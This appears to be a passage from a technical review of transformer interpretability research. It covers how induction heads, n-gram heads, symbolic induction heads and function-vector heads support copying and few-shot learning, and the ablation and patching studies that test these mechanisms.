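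D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, work out the mathematics for a related kind of partial match, in which only some of the last few tokens agree. They construct a two-layer transformer for sequences in which each token depends on the previous *k*. Its first layer has *k* heads, and each copies one of the *k* preceding tokens into the current position. A single head in the second layer compares the last *k* tokens with every earlier run of *k* tokens, and its attention to the token after each run follows

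$$a \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{r \in M} \beta_r\Big)$$

*M* is the set of places at which the two runs agree, and $\beta_r$ is how much agreement at place *r* counts. If *k* is 2 and each $\beta_r$ is 2, a full match has a weight of 54.6, a one-token match 7.4 and no match 1. Eight one-token matches followed by "cat" would then slightly outweigh one full match followed by "dog" (59 to 55). As the $\beta_r$ grow, the weight of other matches becomes negligible next to that of a full match, so exact copying is a limiting case of this circuit.

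D'Angelo and colleagues trained transformers, including some of standard design, on such sequences and found the predicted attention patterns. The construction also suggests a use for the attention sink. Attention to a special token at the start adds the same small amount to every possible continuation, which keeps the prediction from becoming too confident after only a few matches. However, the construction only distinguishes identical tokens from different ones, so the result explains partial repeats but not synonyms.

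### Matches on more than one token

Some heads match on a run of several tokens, called an n-gram. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found n-gram heads in transformers trained on artificial languages. Each language comes from a random automaton, which is a set of states with rules for which symbol can come next. Every prompt contains 10 to 20 strings from a language the model hasn't seen before, and the model has to predict the next symbol.

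They examined a model with eight layers and one head per layer. The heads in layers 2 and 3 both attend to the previous token, so they can bring information about the last two tokens to each position. The head in layer 5 then attends to whatever followed earlier copies of those two tokens. For example, when the text ends in "nh", it attends to the symbols that came after "nh" before. It didn't seem to attend more to symbols that the automaton had produced from the same state, though one might expect it to if the model were inferring the language's actual rules.

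The predictions of a larger, 12-layer model also resembled n-gram counting. Akyürek and colleagues measured the distance between sets of predictions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The model's predictions were 0.21 from those of a program that counts what followed the last two tokens, and 0.36 from the true probabilities of the language. They were closest, at 0.16, to those of a small network that combined the counts for matches of two tokens, one token and none. D'Angelo and colleagues' formula would produce roughly this combination.

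An n-gram head is stricter than an ordinary induction head because it needs a longer match. It fits the looser rule only if it also gives some weight to partial matches. But the case for a single mechanism is good, since the circuit is the ordinary induction circuit with another previous-token head added. Removing the previous-token heads would test this. If either one is removed, the layer-5 head should go back to matching on one token, and if both are removed, it should stop matching at all.

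Akyürek and colleagues instead built n-gram heads into models of 340 million parameters and trained them on ordinary text. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, fell by up to 6.7%. Longer matches therefore help models predict natural language, though this doesn't show that models develop such heads on their own.

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) provides evidence that they do. In a 7-billion-parameter model reading prose, a token that follows a two-token match gets more than twice the attention of one that follows a one-token match, and a token that follows a three-token match gets even more. The study also compared the heads' attention with a rule that ranks earlier occurrences by how much of the recent text they repeat. In four out of five cases where the two differed, no occurrence had a longer match than the others, but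 the heads still attended more to one of them. Something other than the immediately preceding tokens must have affected the match.

### Choosing among several earlier matches

A token often has more than one earlier successor. If a text mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco, the basic rule doesn't determine which name should follow the next "San". Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, studied this choice in Qwen2.5-1.5B, by giving it a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row. Induction heads in the same layer (15) distributed their attention differently:

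| Head | Where it attends |
|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly the latest repetition |
| 4 | All repetitions about equally |
| 6 | Mostly the first repetition |
| 7 | All repetitions about equally, including tokens around the successor |

When Saanum and Schulz scrambled the third repetition, heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to it. They then mixed three scrambled versions of the phrase, each repeated three times. The versions contained the same tokens in different orders, so the right successor depended on the version. Head 7 at first attended equally to successors from all three versions, but after three repetitions it attended mainly to those from the matching version.

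These attention maps cover only one phrase and its variants, and they don't show that the model's predictions depend on where the heads attend. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, tested that dependence with ablations. Their prompts arrange the same eight random tokens in four different orders and repeat each order eight times, with the repetitions shuffled together. In three Qwen2.5 models, some induction heads in later layers came to attend to successors from the right order, while others in earlier layers did not. Zero-ablating all the induction heads reduced accuracy to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model became much less accurate but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of random other heads had little effect.

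The ablation removed both kinds of induction head, so it doesn't show the effect of removing only those that choose well. There is more specific evidence on how they choose. Saanum and colleagues trained simple classifiers on each head's output to detect whether the current group of tokens had the same order as the previous group. The classifiers were more than 90% accurate for several heads. One of these, head 4 of layer 13 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, attends to the previous token. When the researchers removed it, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, but it almost completely lost its preference for the right order.

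This looks like the ordinary circuit with more information in the marks. The removed head had been supplying information about the wider context, and the simple mark of the previous token probably still came from other heads that also write it. Patching could test this explanation more directly, by taking the output of the context-supplying heads from a passage in one order and inserting it into a passage in another. If the induction head's attention then moved to the successors from the inserted order, that would show that the context-supplying heads control where it attends.

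The same heads also help with ordinary sentences. Saanum and colleagues wrote 16 prompts with two possible successors and presented each with its examples in both orders. One prompt mentions the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, then ends "After seeing the Alamo, I realized how much I liked San". On average, the heads that had done well on the random tokens attended more to the correct successor, while heads that had done badly showed no preference.

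Some of these prompts require more than comparing nearby words. In one, the model has to choose between David Chen and David Lee when told that the surname has three letters. If an induction head attends to "Lee" in such a case, earlier layers must already have computed something about the answer and added it to the residual stream. The head then copies the name that other components selected, so removing the head would break the answer without showing where the model solved the problem.

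A simpler form of context dependence appears in Llama-2-7b. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) examined its induction heads in texts that repeat an item from an earlier sentence. The heads attended strongly to the earlier occurrence when the later phrase kept the same order and wording, but not in a control text.

### Translation and categories

Olsson and colleagues supported their looser rule with examples of individual heads from their 13-billion-parameter model. One head, in layer 7 of 40, takes part in translation between English, French and German. As the model reads a sentence that appeared earlier in another language, this head attends to the word in the earlier version whose meaning comes next. Its attention jumps back and forth where the languages order their words differently. The head matches words approximately and changes what it outputs instead of copying it exactly,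 which fits the low copying score mentioned earlier.

Another head matches categories. The prompt consists of short phrases such as "April fish", each followed by a colon and a number for which of four types it belongs to. The model has to supply the number for a new phrase. At the colon after "January bird", the head attends mainly to the number after "April fish", which is also a month and an animal, rather than the number after "grey bird", which shares a word but belongs to a different type. Across a range of similar problems, about 65% of the head's attention went to the right positions, compared with at most 25% if it had divided its attention evenly among four equally common types.

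This head scores 0.94 on prefix matching and 0.69 on copying, so it also copies random tokens. It matches months approximately, because they resemble one another, but it can copy the number exactly.

Olsson and colleagues offer two explanations for why one head does both jobs. The head may apply a general rule that includes literal copying as a special case, just as translating English into English would be copying. Or it may copy literally when it reads the tokens directly and match abstractly when it reads what earlier layers have added. Either would count as a single mechanism. The head's layer matters for the second explanation because a later head has more layers before it to prepare such information, but Olsson and colleagues put the category head in layer 8 in one passage and in layer 26 in another.

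They present these heads only as examples, so the overlap could be unusual. Feucht and colleagues' results suggest that it may be, because in Llama-2-7b copying nonsense and translating depended mostly on different heads. The most useful test of the category head would be to change its input but not its weights. An experimenter could replace the residual stream at the colon after "January bird" with the one from a line about colours and animals. If the head applies the same matching rule to richer vectors, it should then attend to the numbers for the colour lines.

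### Heads that write a related word

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, looked for what they call semantic induction heads, which attend to one word and raise the logit of a related one. Such a head might attend to "pen" and raise the logit of "nice", which described the pen earlier, or "writing", which is what the pen is for.

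They tested InternLM2-1.8B, which has 384 heads, on 1,000 texts with labelled relations. For each pair of related words, they selected the heads that attended to the first word at least 2.2 times as strongly as to any other. They then calculated each head's relation index, which is the second word's share of the total rise in probability among words already in the text. If a head raises the probability of the second word, "writing", by 0.03 above the average and that of the other words by a total of 0.07, its index is 0.3.

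The highest indexes were close to 0.3 for the relations between a verb and its subject or object, and a little lower for modifiers such as "nice". When Ren and colleagues replaced the second word with the tenth token of the text, every index was below 0.1. They also tested seven semantic relations, such as "part of" and "used for", and found that 5 to 15 heads encoded each.

The comparison with the tenth token is a weak control. Grammatically related words tend to be close together, but the tenth token can be anywhere. An unrelated word at the same distance would be a better comparison, because a previous-token head may already have written "nice" into the residual stream at "pen". A head that attends to "pen" and copies that information would then raise the logit of "nice" without representing any grammatical relation.

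In the tests for meaning, Ren and colleagues replaced the related terms with single capital letters, so that each was one token. The model can't have learned in training that Q is used for P in this text, so a head that raises P when it attends to Q must be using information from the prompt, perhaps information that earlier layers stored at Q. If so, it could be an ordinary copying head reading a vector that contains more than the identity of Q. To test this, one could replace only the information stored at Q with that from a text where Q is related to R, and check whether the head then raises R.

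These heads share less with induction heads than their name suggests. Ren and colleagues' test covers only what a head writes. It doesn't require the current token to have occurred before, so there is no match between A\* and A.

Ren and colleagues argue from timing that the heads matter for in-context learning. They trained a model of about a billion parameters from scratch. It learned to follow the format of labelled examples after about 1.6 billion tokens, and to give the right labels after about 4 billion. At about that later point, some heads' relation indexes began to rise, while the copying scores of some others began to fall. Ren and colleagues suggest that copying can hurt when the right answer isn't the copied token. They didn't remove the heads to test whether the labels depended on them.

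### Matching by role alone

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied role matching in Llama3-70B. Each prompt has two complete groups of three words and a third group with its last word missing. The groups use randomly chosen English tokens and follow either an ABA pattern ("cup lid cup") or an ABB pattern ("cup lid lid"). The model was 95% accurate.

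They propose that it solves the task in three steps:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the words within each group and mark the last one as a repeat of the first or the second.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads attend from the end of the prompt to the last word of each earlier group and read its role.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads find the word with that role in the current group and copy it.

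Ordinary induction would carry the word itself forward. Here the symbolic induction head carries only its role, and the retrieval head supplies the word.

The patching experiment uses two prompts to test whether a head carries words or their roles in the pattern. "Cup lid cup, fox pen fox, sun map" follows ABA, and "lid cup cup, pen fox fox, map sun" follows ABB. The right answer to both is "sun", and the complete groups end in the same words. If a head carries words, patching its output from the second prompt into the first should leave the answer as "sun". If it carries the role "repeat of the second word", the answer should become "map", which is wrong for both prompts. Patching symbol abstraction heads at the last word of each complete group, or symbolic induction heads at the end of the prompt, pushed the model towards "map".

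Yang and colleagues also removed each type of head, starting with those that had the largest effects, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead started with the heads in the same layers that had the smallest effects, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to get the same result. This is a weaker test than removing random heads, because it deliberately avoids every head that might be useful. The experiments also used only 20 prompts for patching and 20 for ablation. Still, the patching result is hard to explain without some representation of roles. The outputs of both kinds of head also kept some information about the particular words, so the representation isn't purely abstract.

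Across the heads of Llama3-70B, the symbolic induction score had a correlation of only 0.13 with the prefix-matching score, but 0.82 with a measure of function-vector heads. Yang and colleagues conclude that different heads perform symbolic and ordinary induction, and that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same. This is the best evidence in these studies that the name "induction" covers different mechanisms. But a correlation over all heads depends heavily on the many that do neither job, and a few strong heads could still do both. Removing the top heads in each ranking and testing the model on both random copying and the ABA task would be a clearer test. The 2024 study of pattern matching described earlier did part of this by removing heads with high prefix-matching scores, but it tested the model on few-shot tasks.

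Models can show the same behaviour but use different mechanisms. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers with the dimensions of GPT-2 small on ABA and ABB patterns. The model they examined developed three symbol abstraction heads in its first layer, but not the symbolic induction and retrieval heads found in Llama. At the end of the prompt, it stored "sun" and "map" in different directions of the residual stream. Later layers rotated those directions for one pattern and not the other, so the right word ended up where the model reads its output.

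Li and Webb measured how much a model relied on roles by replacing the average marking for one pattern with that for the other and counting how often the answer switched. This flip rate was only 5% in models that had learned two patterns with a vocabulary of 100 tokens, although those models had reached 95% accuracy. With ten patterns, it rose to 95%. The models trained on two patterns must have been solving the task another way, probably by using statistics about individual tokens. Their flip rate rose sharply only when training continued long after they reached 95% accuracy.

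MLP-only networks, which have no attention heads, also showed high flip rates when Li and Webb trained them on a large vocabulary. A high flip rate is therefore evidence that a model represents and uses roles, but finding the heads responsible still requires ablating or patching them.

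## Whether few-shot learning depends on copying heads

In the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the right continuation is "Cairo", which isn't in the prompt. An induction head could copy "Athens" or "Beijing", but either would be wrong. Researchers call this kind of task abstractive. In an extractive task, the prompt contains the answer, as in "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:", where the model must pick "pen".

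Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that induction heads might produce most in-context learning in large models. Researchers now disagree about whether this includes few-shot learning. One study found that few-shot accuracy can drop sharply without the strongest induction heads, and another found that it hardly changes. Some researchers may have credited the wrong heads, because a head can show a strong induction pattern but help with few-shot learning for another reason.

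### How researchers find function-vector heads

The main alternative to induction heads is the function-vector head, whose output carries which task the examples demonstrate. Hendel and colleagues (2023) and Todd and colleagues (2024) discovered function vectors independently. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, find the heads by Todd and colleagues' method:

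1. Run the model on many correct prompts for one task, such as giving antonyms, and average the head's output over them.
2. Shuffle the answers within each prompt, so that "hot: cold, big: small" becomes "hot: small, big: cold" and the examples no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt with the head's output replaced by the average, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

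For a head *a*, a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ and a right answer *y*, the score is

$$S_{FV}(a \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $\bar a^{\,t}$ is the head's average output on task *t*, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability the model gives to *y*. If the average raises the probability of "slow" after "fast" from 0.05 to 0.12, the head scores 0.07 on that prompt. Yin and Steinhardt average the score over 37 tasks, with 100 prompts per task.

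The antonym prompts use different words, so averaging removes most of the information about specific words and leaves what the prompts share. The inserted output is also the same for every question, so it can't supply "slow" to one question and "dry" to another. Later layers have to compute the answer from the question and the task.

The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the top 2% of these heads. Yin and Steinhardt added this vector to the residual stream a third of the way through the layers while the model read shuffled prompts. In most models this restored most of the accuracy lost to the shuffling, with Pythia 2.8B the exception.

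### Removing the heads with the strongest induction pattern

The best evidence that few-shot learning needs induction heads comes from *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, by Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova. They ranked the heads of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by prefix-matching score and mean-ablated the top 1% (about ten heads in Llama-3-8B) or 3%. As a control, they ablated a matched random set of heads.

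Their letter tasks, of the kind Doan and colleagues later used, label a sequence "Foo" if it follows the pattern and "Bar" if it doesn't. In the word tasks, a fruit followed by an animal might be "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession "Bar". In the versions with two labels, if the question was "mango shark", the examples never included a pair such as "mango monkey", so the model had to match categories rather than find the same word again.

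Removing 1% of the heads lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on repeated letters from 91.3% to 59.7%, where guessing gives 50%. This drop of 31.6 percentage points is the largest that Crosbie and Shutova found with 1% removed. Removing random heads as a control lowered accuracy by 5.4 points. The table shows accuracy (%) when they intervened on 3% of the heads. Prompts had 20 examples for the four-label tasks and ten for the others.

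| Model and task | Intact | Induction heads removed | Induction pattern blocked | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repeated letters | 91.3 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 40.8 | 45.2 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2-20B, repeated letters | 88.1 | 72.5 | 61.2 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, two labels | 95.6 | 89.1 | 83.3 | 96.3 |
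| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, four labels | 77.3 | 41.3 | 37.4 | 73.1 |

For the "pattern blocked" column, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but stopped each token from attending to tokens that followed earlier tokens similar to it. They set those match scores to minus infinity, which makes the attention weights zero. At the last colon in the prompt, for example, a blocked head can't attend to the labels, which followed earlier colons.

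In Llama-3-8B, blocking this pattern did nearly as much damage as removing the heads, except on the two-label word tasks with ten examples. In InternLM2-20B, blocking did more damage than removal, probably because a blocked head still has to attend somewhere and so writes misleading information into the residual stream, whereas mean ablation writes only an average.

The blocking test is good evidence that these heads matter because of where they attend, but it doesn't show that they copy what they attend to. A head that infers the task from the examples may need to attend to the same labels. For example, the symbolic induction heads in Llama3-70B, described in the previous section, attend from the end of the prompt to the last word of each earlier group and also score highly as function-vector heads.

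Crosbie and Shutova also tested ordinary language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is subjective. They measured the benefit of examples as accuracy with ten examples minus accuracy with none. Removing induction heads that made up 1% of Llama-3-8B's heads reduced this benefit by 63.8% on the subjectivity task, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On a sentiment task the reduction was 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without them. The exception was hate-speech detection, where removing induction heads did no more harm than removing random ones.

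When Crosbie and Shutova replaced "Yes" and "No" with the meaningless labels "Foo" and "Bar", removing the top 1% of heads lowered Llama-3-8B's performance by around 20% on the three tasks it could still do. Removing 3% did not lower it further, so the heads responsible are probably among the top ten. They acknowledge that this kind of ablation can't show that induction heads are the only mechanism involved.

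### Removing function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama-2-7b. They counted the top 2% of heads in each ranking as heads of that kind. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five.

Four of the models are too small for this comparison to be informative. Pythia 1B has 128 heads, so each group has only two or three members, and a single shared head would be an overlap of at least a third. These four must therefore be among the seven with no overlap. In a model with 1,024 heads, each group has about 20, and an overlap of 5% to 15% means one to three shared heads.

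The rankings are still related. In most models, function-vector heads are at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction scores, and induction heads are at about the same percentile for function-vector scores. In a model with 1,024 heads, the typical function-vector head would rank between about 50th and 100th for induction. That is outside the top 2%, but an experimenter who removed the 100 heads with the highest induction scores would probably remove it too.

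Yin and Steinhardt mean-ablated 1% to 20% of the heads and measured ten-shot accuracy on 19 tasks that they hadn't used to score the heads. Accuracy fell most when they ablated function-vector heads, less when they ablated induction heads, and least when they ablated random heads. The gap between the effects of ablating function-vector heads and induction heads was wider in larger models, but it narrowed as they ablated more heads, probably because the two sets overlapped more.

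They then repeated the ablations, but when removing induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% for function vectors and took the next one in the induction ranking. When removing function-vector heads, they likewise skipped the top 2% of induction heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The two kinds had similar effects only in the smallest model, Pythia 70M.

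Function-vector heads matter more in larger models, but stronger individual heads can't explain this, because function-vector scores don't rise with model size. Llama-2-7b and Pythia 70M both have low scores, while Pythia 1B and 1.4B have the highest.

The comparison also favours function-vector heads. Their score measures how much they promote the right answer in few-shot prompts, so ranking heads by it should find those that matter for few-shot accuracy. An induction score instead measures attention to random tokens. Using new tasks for the ablations guards against heads that suit only the scoring tasks, but it doesn't remove this advantage.

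The exclusion rule adds to it by removing from the induction group the heads that had helped most on few-shot prompts. The result is strong evidence that an induction pattern alone doesn't make a head important for these tasks, but weaker evidence that copying is unimportant, because a head with both roles might help partly by copying. The remaining function-vector heads could also do some induction, since the rule excludes only the strongest 2% of induction heads.

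### Why the two studies can both be right

Yin and Steinhardt attribute the difference between their results and earlier research to the measure of in-context learning, heads that serve as both induction and function-vector heads, and model size. They consider the measure the most important. Olsson and colleagues had measured in-context learning by comparing the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, but removing function-vector heads affected few-shot accuracy more. Text contains many repeated names and phrases, so a model that copies well predicts later tokens better even if it learns no task from examples.

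But neither the measure nor the model size can explain the conflict with Crosbie and Shutova. They measured few-shot accuracy directly, and both of their models are larger than any of the 12. The remaining possible explanations are the tasks and the heads that have both roles.

The tasks differ in whether copying can supply the answer. In Crosbie and Shutova's few-shot prompts, the examples contain the possible labels, such as "Foo" and "Bar" or "Yes" and "No", and the model only has to choose one. An induction head that attends to the labels of similar examples can directly raise the probability of the right label. Yin and Steinhardt took most of their tasks from a collection that includes antonyms and capital cities, where the examples usually don't contain the answer. If this difference explains the results, induction heads should matter much more for choosing among labels than for producing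 words that aren't in the examples.

Heads that act as both induction heads and function-vector heads could explain the conflict even if the tasks made no difference. Crosbie and Shutova chose heads by prefix matching alone, so their top 31 in Llama-3-8B may include function-vector heads. If removing a few of these causes most of the damage, induction would look responsible because the whole group has high prefix-matching scores.

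Repeating the letter and word tasks with Yin and Steinhardt's exclusion rule could distinguish between these explanations. If accuracy still collapsed without the purer induction heads, the tasks would be the better explanation. If accuracy barely changed, the better explanation would be heads with both roles. The two types of head could also act together, since an induction head that chooses between labels may need a function-vector head to indicate the task.

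### Function-vector heads that began as induction heads

Training may explain why some heads have both roles. Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads at eight points in the training of each of the seven Pythia models. Strong induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which then declined as their function-vector scores rose. No head with a high function-vector score later became an induction head.

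Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction could be a stepping stone, with a head first learning to find and copy what followed a similar token, and then learning to extract the task from the same positions. They also consider that these heads may keep doing induction but combine it with other work, which would make their attention more varied and lower their induction scores. They think this explanation fits less well, because function-vector heads without high induction scores also matter for accuracy. Induction can't be a necessary stage for every head, though, because some function-vector heads had low induction scores throughout training.

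Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads did, so something other than mature function-vector heads must have produced the early gains. Induction heads are the obvious candidates, although the timing alone doesn't establish that they were responsible. Whether few-shot learning depends on copying may therefore change during training, much as it changes with model size.

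### Separating the task from the word

Function-vector heads also overlap with concept induction heads, which copy the meanings of words. Feucht and colleagues found that the head with the highest concept copying score was also the strongest function-vector head, by a large margin, in both Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. Across all heads, the two scores were weakly positively correlated in all four models they studied.

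Translation can distinguish what the two groups of heads carry, because it depends on both the word being translated and the output language. In the patching experiments described earlier, inserting the outputs of concept heads from one translation prompt into another changed the word but not the output language, while inserting the outputs of function-vector heads changed the language but not the word. For example, inserting function-vector head outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian prompt made the model translate the German word into English.

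If the function-vector heads had carried the French word, the model should have switched to that word. In the Llama models, the strongest head belongs to both groups, so the opposite results must come from the other heads patched with it. The shared head may carry both kinds of information, or its effect may be small compared with that of the rest of the group.

Removing function-vector heads also harmed translation and the other tasks that don't involve exact copying. The earlier ablations found that removing concept heads harms translation too. An experimenter therefore can't tell from a fall in accuracy whether the model has lost the word to translate or the task to perform, but can find out by patching.

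### Training a model to copy less

A finished model can't show whether abstractive learning needed induction heads in order to develop. Şahin and colleagues tested this with HAPAX, the training method described earlier that gives a model less reason to copy. The name comes from *hapax legomenon*, a term for a word that occurs only once in a text. HAPAX leaves out of the loss every position *j* in the set

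$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\}$$

If "Mrs Dursley" occurs twice, the second "Dursley" doesn't count towards the loss, because a model could predict it by copying. The token stays in the input, so the model can still use it to predict later ones.

Having fewer tokens to learn from doesn't fully explain the HAPAX model's 66% lower accuracy at repeating random tokens. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model's accuracy was 93.7%. A model with as many positions left out as the HAPAX model, but chosen at random, reached 93.5%, while the HAPAX model reached only 13.3%. The HAPAX model also did worse on almost every extractive task where the difference was statistically significant.

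Şahin and colleagues found that abstractive learning persisted. They tested 34 abstractive tasks with five examples per prompt. They also ran a version in which no example shared the question's answer, so copying an answer would always be wrong. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Tasks | Ordinary, standard | HAPAX, standard | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
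| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Word forms, synonyms and antonyms (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Whole sentences or questions (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |

The HAPAX model's lead when the correct answer is excluded from the examples is partly due to the design of the test. Sentiment classification has only two labels, so if the correct answer is "positive", all five examples are labelled "negative". A model that tends to copy labels will fail. The ordinary model's sentiment accuracy fell from 64.6% to 2.7%, which suggests that it relied heavily on the labels in the prompt.

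The translation and word-form tasks are a fairer comparison, because excluding the answer makes almost no difference to them. The HAPAX model did better on both, scoring 78.2% against 55.3% on forming the past tense, for example. At least at this size, a model can learn these tasks from examples about as well with much weaker copying. Accuracy is low on many tasks, though, and the main comparison uses one training run of each model. A comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

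HAPAX didn't eliminate copying. Its accuracy on random tokens rose from about a seventh of the ordinary model's at step 5,000 to about a third by the end. A stricter version, which also left out repeats of similar tokens such as "National" with and without a leading space, cut copying by 89%. Its abstractive accuracy was only 10.9% on the standard test, but its training left 52.5% of tokens out of the loss, which could account for much of the drop.

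Function-vector heads still developed under HAPAX and still mattered for abstractive tasks. This weakens the idea that function-vector heads need strong induction heads in order to form. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in training, but only one did in the HAPAX model. The weaker copying that remained might still have helped function-vector heads form.

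The experiment also shows that prefix-matching scores, which measure only attention, can misidentify heads that oppose copying as induction heads. Of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest scores, six lowered the probability of the token they should have copied, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model.

Şahin and colleagues found further support for Yin and Steinhardt's point about measurement. During training, the HAPAX model learned abstractive tasks but got worse on the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. On texts where copying couldn't predict either token, the HAPAX model did at least as well on this measure as the ordinary model.

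### Training a model to copy more

If few-shot learning depended mainly on the strength of induction heads, extra training on copying should improve it. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* tested this on models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters by adding synthetic sequences to the ordinary training text. For some models, each sequence was 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. For others, the second 20 tokens were the first 20 in reverse order, and a third group received a mixture of both kinds. The share of added sequences gradually fell to zero during training, and all models of a given size used the same amount of computation.

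Training on the extra sequences made little difference on standard benchmarks. At a billion parameters, the best model trained with them averaged 24.3, against 24.2 for the model trained only on ordinary text. On 19 short tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the model trained only on ordinary text did best.

The researchers also ablated the strongest induction heads in each layer, or an equal number of random heads. The table shows the change in average score on the 19 tasks for the billion-parameter models, relative to each intact model.

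| Training text | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| With repeated sequences | −14.5% | −2.6% |
| With reversed sequences | −12.9% | +0.7% |
| With both | −8.7% | −4.0% |

Removing induction heads did the most harm to the model that had no extra practice. The researchers conclude that practice creates more induction activity, spread over redundant heads, without making the model depend on it more. That account is plausible for the two smaller sizes, where practice made induction heads appear in earlier layers. It fits the billion-parameter models less well, because the one trained on ordinary text had higher early peaks in induction scores, and 12 of its selected heads had positive scores, compared with six in the one trained on repeated sequences.

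Practice may also have hurt because the extra sequences replaced ordinary text. At a billion parameters, perplexity on ordinary text was 14.9 with the extra sequences and 14.1 without them. The ablation didn't exclude function-vector heads either, so the 19.5% fall is ambiguous in the same way as Crosbie and Shutova's results. The study does establish that a measurable induction pattern and better few-shot performance don't always occur together.

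### Copying a form or building a new one

In most few-shot tests, a model could reach the right answer either by imitating a similar example or by applying a rule. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task where the two methods give different answers. The prompt defines four endings for made-up words: "-il" for small, "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then gives three examples that combine endings, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and the model has to produce the word for "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

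Six of 17 models gave the copied answer at least 70% of the combined probability of the copied and right answers, eight gave it at most 30%, and three were in between. Size didn't determine the result. Pythia-12B gave the copied answer more probability, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B gave the right answer more.

To find out which part of the prompt determined the answer, Yang and colleagues blocked attention either to the conflicting ending "-um" or to the requested value "many". In OLMo-2-7B, blocking "-um" had the larger effect at first, but between 336 and 630 billion tokens into training, blocking "many" came to have the larger effect. The model did not beat chance at choosing among the four possible combinations until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it did not write the right form without being given choices until about 3.6 trillion.

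They then tested whether copying was preventing the model from using an ability it already had. They continued training SmolLM2-360M with a penalty on ten heads that favoured the copied answer, until those heads gave almost no attention to the conflicting ending. The balance between the two answers shifted, but the model still never wrote the right form.

Training on the use of definitions did produce it. When Yang and colleagues replaced 3% of SmolLM2-1.7B's training text with documents that define endings and then ask for them, the copied answer's share fell from 82% to almost nothing within 50 million tokens. By then the model wrote the right form 56% of the time, and by the end of training it almost always did. The improvement was specific to this kind of exercise. Five larger models given similar training didn't improve generally on other tests of combining rules, and two of them got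 worse on one of those tests.

The ten penalised heads aren't necessarily induction heads, because Yang and colleagues chose them by their direct effect on the copied answer rather than by prefix matching. The task also covers only one kind of rule. Still, the result affects how to interpret ablations of copying heads in few-shot tasks. A model that fails after losing these heads may have lost a shortcut to the answer, while a model that succeeds must already have had another way to produce it.

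## How head scores and controls mislead in large models

Researchers may have disagreed about few-shot learning partly because they chose heads in different ways. Similar problems arise when they only want to identify which heads copy. They usually score every head, remove the highest-scoring ones, and compare the damage with that from removing random heads. An error at any step can lead them to credit the wrong heads or miss some of the right ones.

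### Tests on random tokens

The prefix-matching test uses random tokens, which rarely form words, so a concept induction head has almost nothing to copy. A cutoff of 0.3 on the prefix-matching score would exclude even head 13.23 of Llama-2-7b, one of the concept heads that Feucht and colleagues found attending most to the next token. The remedy is to add a second test that a head can't pass by copying single tokens, such as translation or the patching test on the second token of "waxwing".

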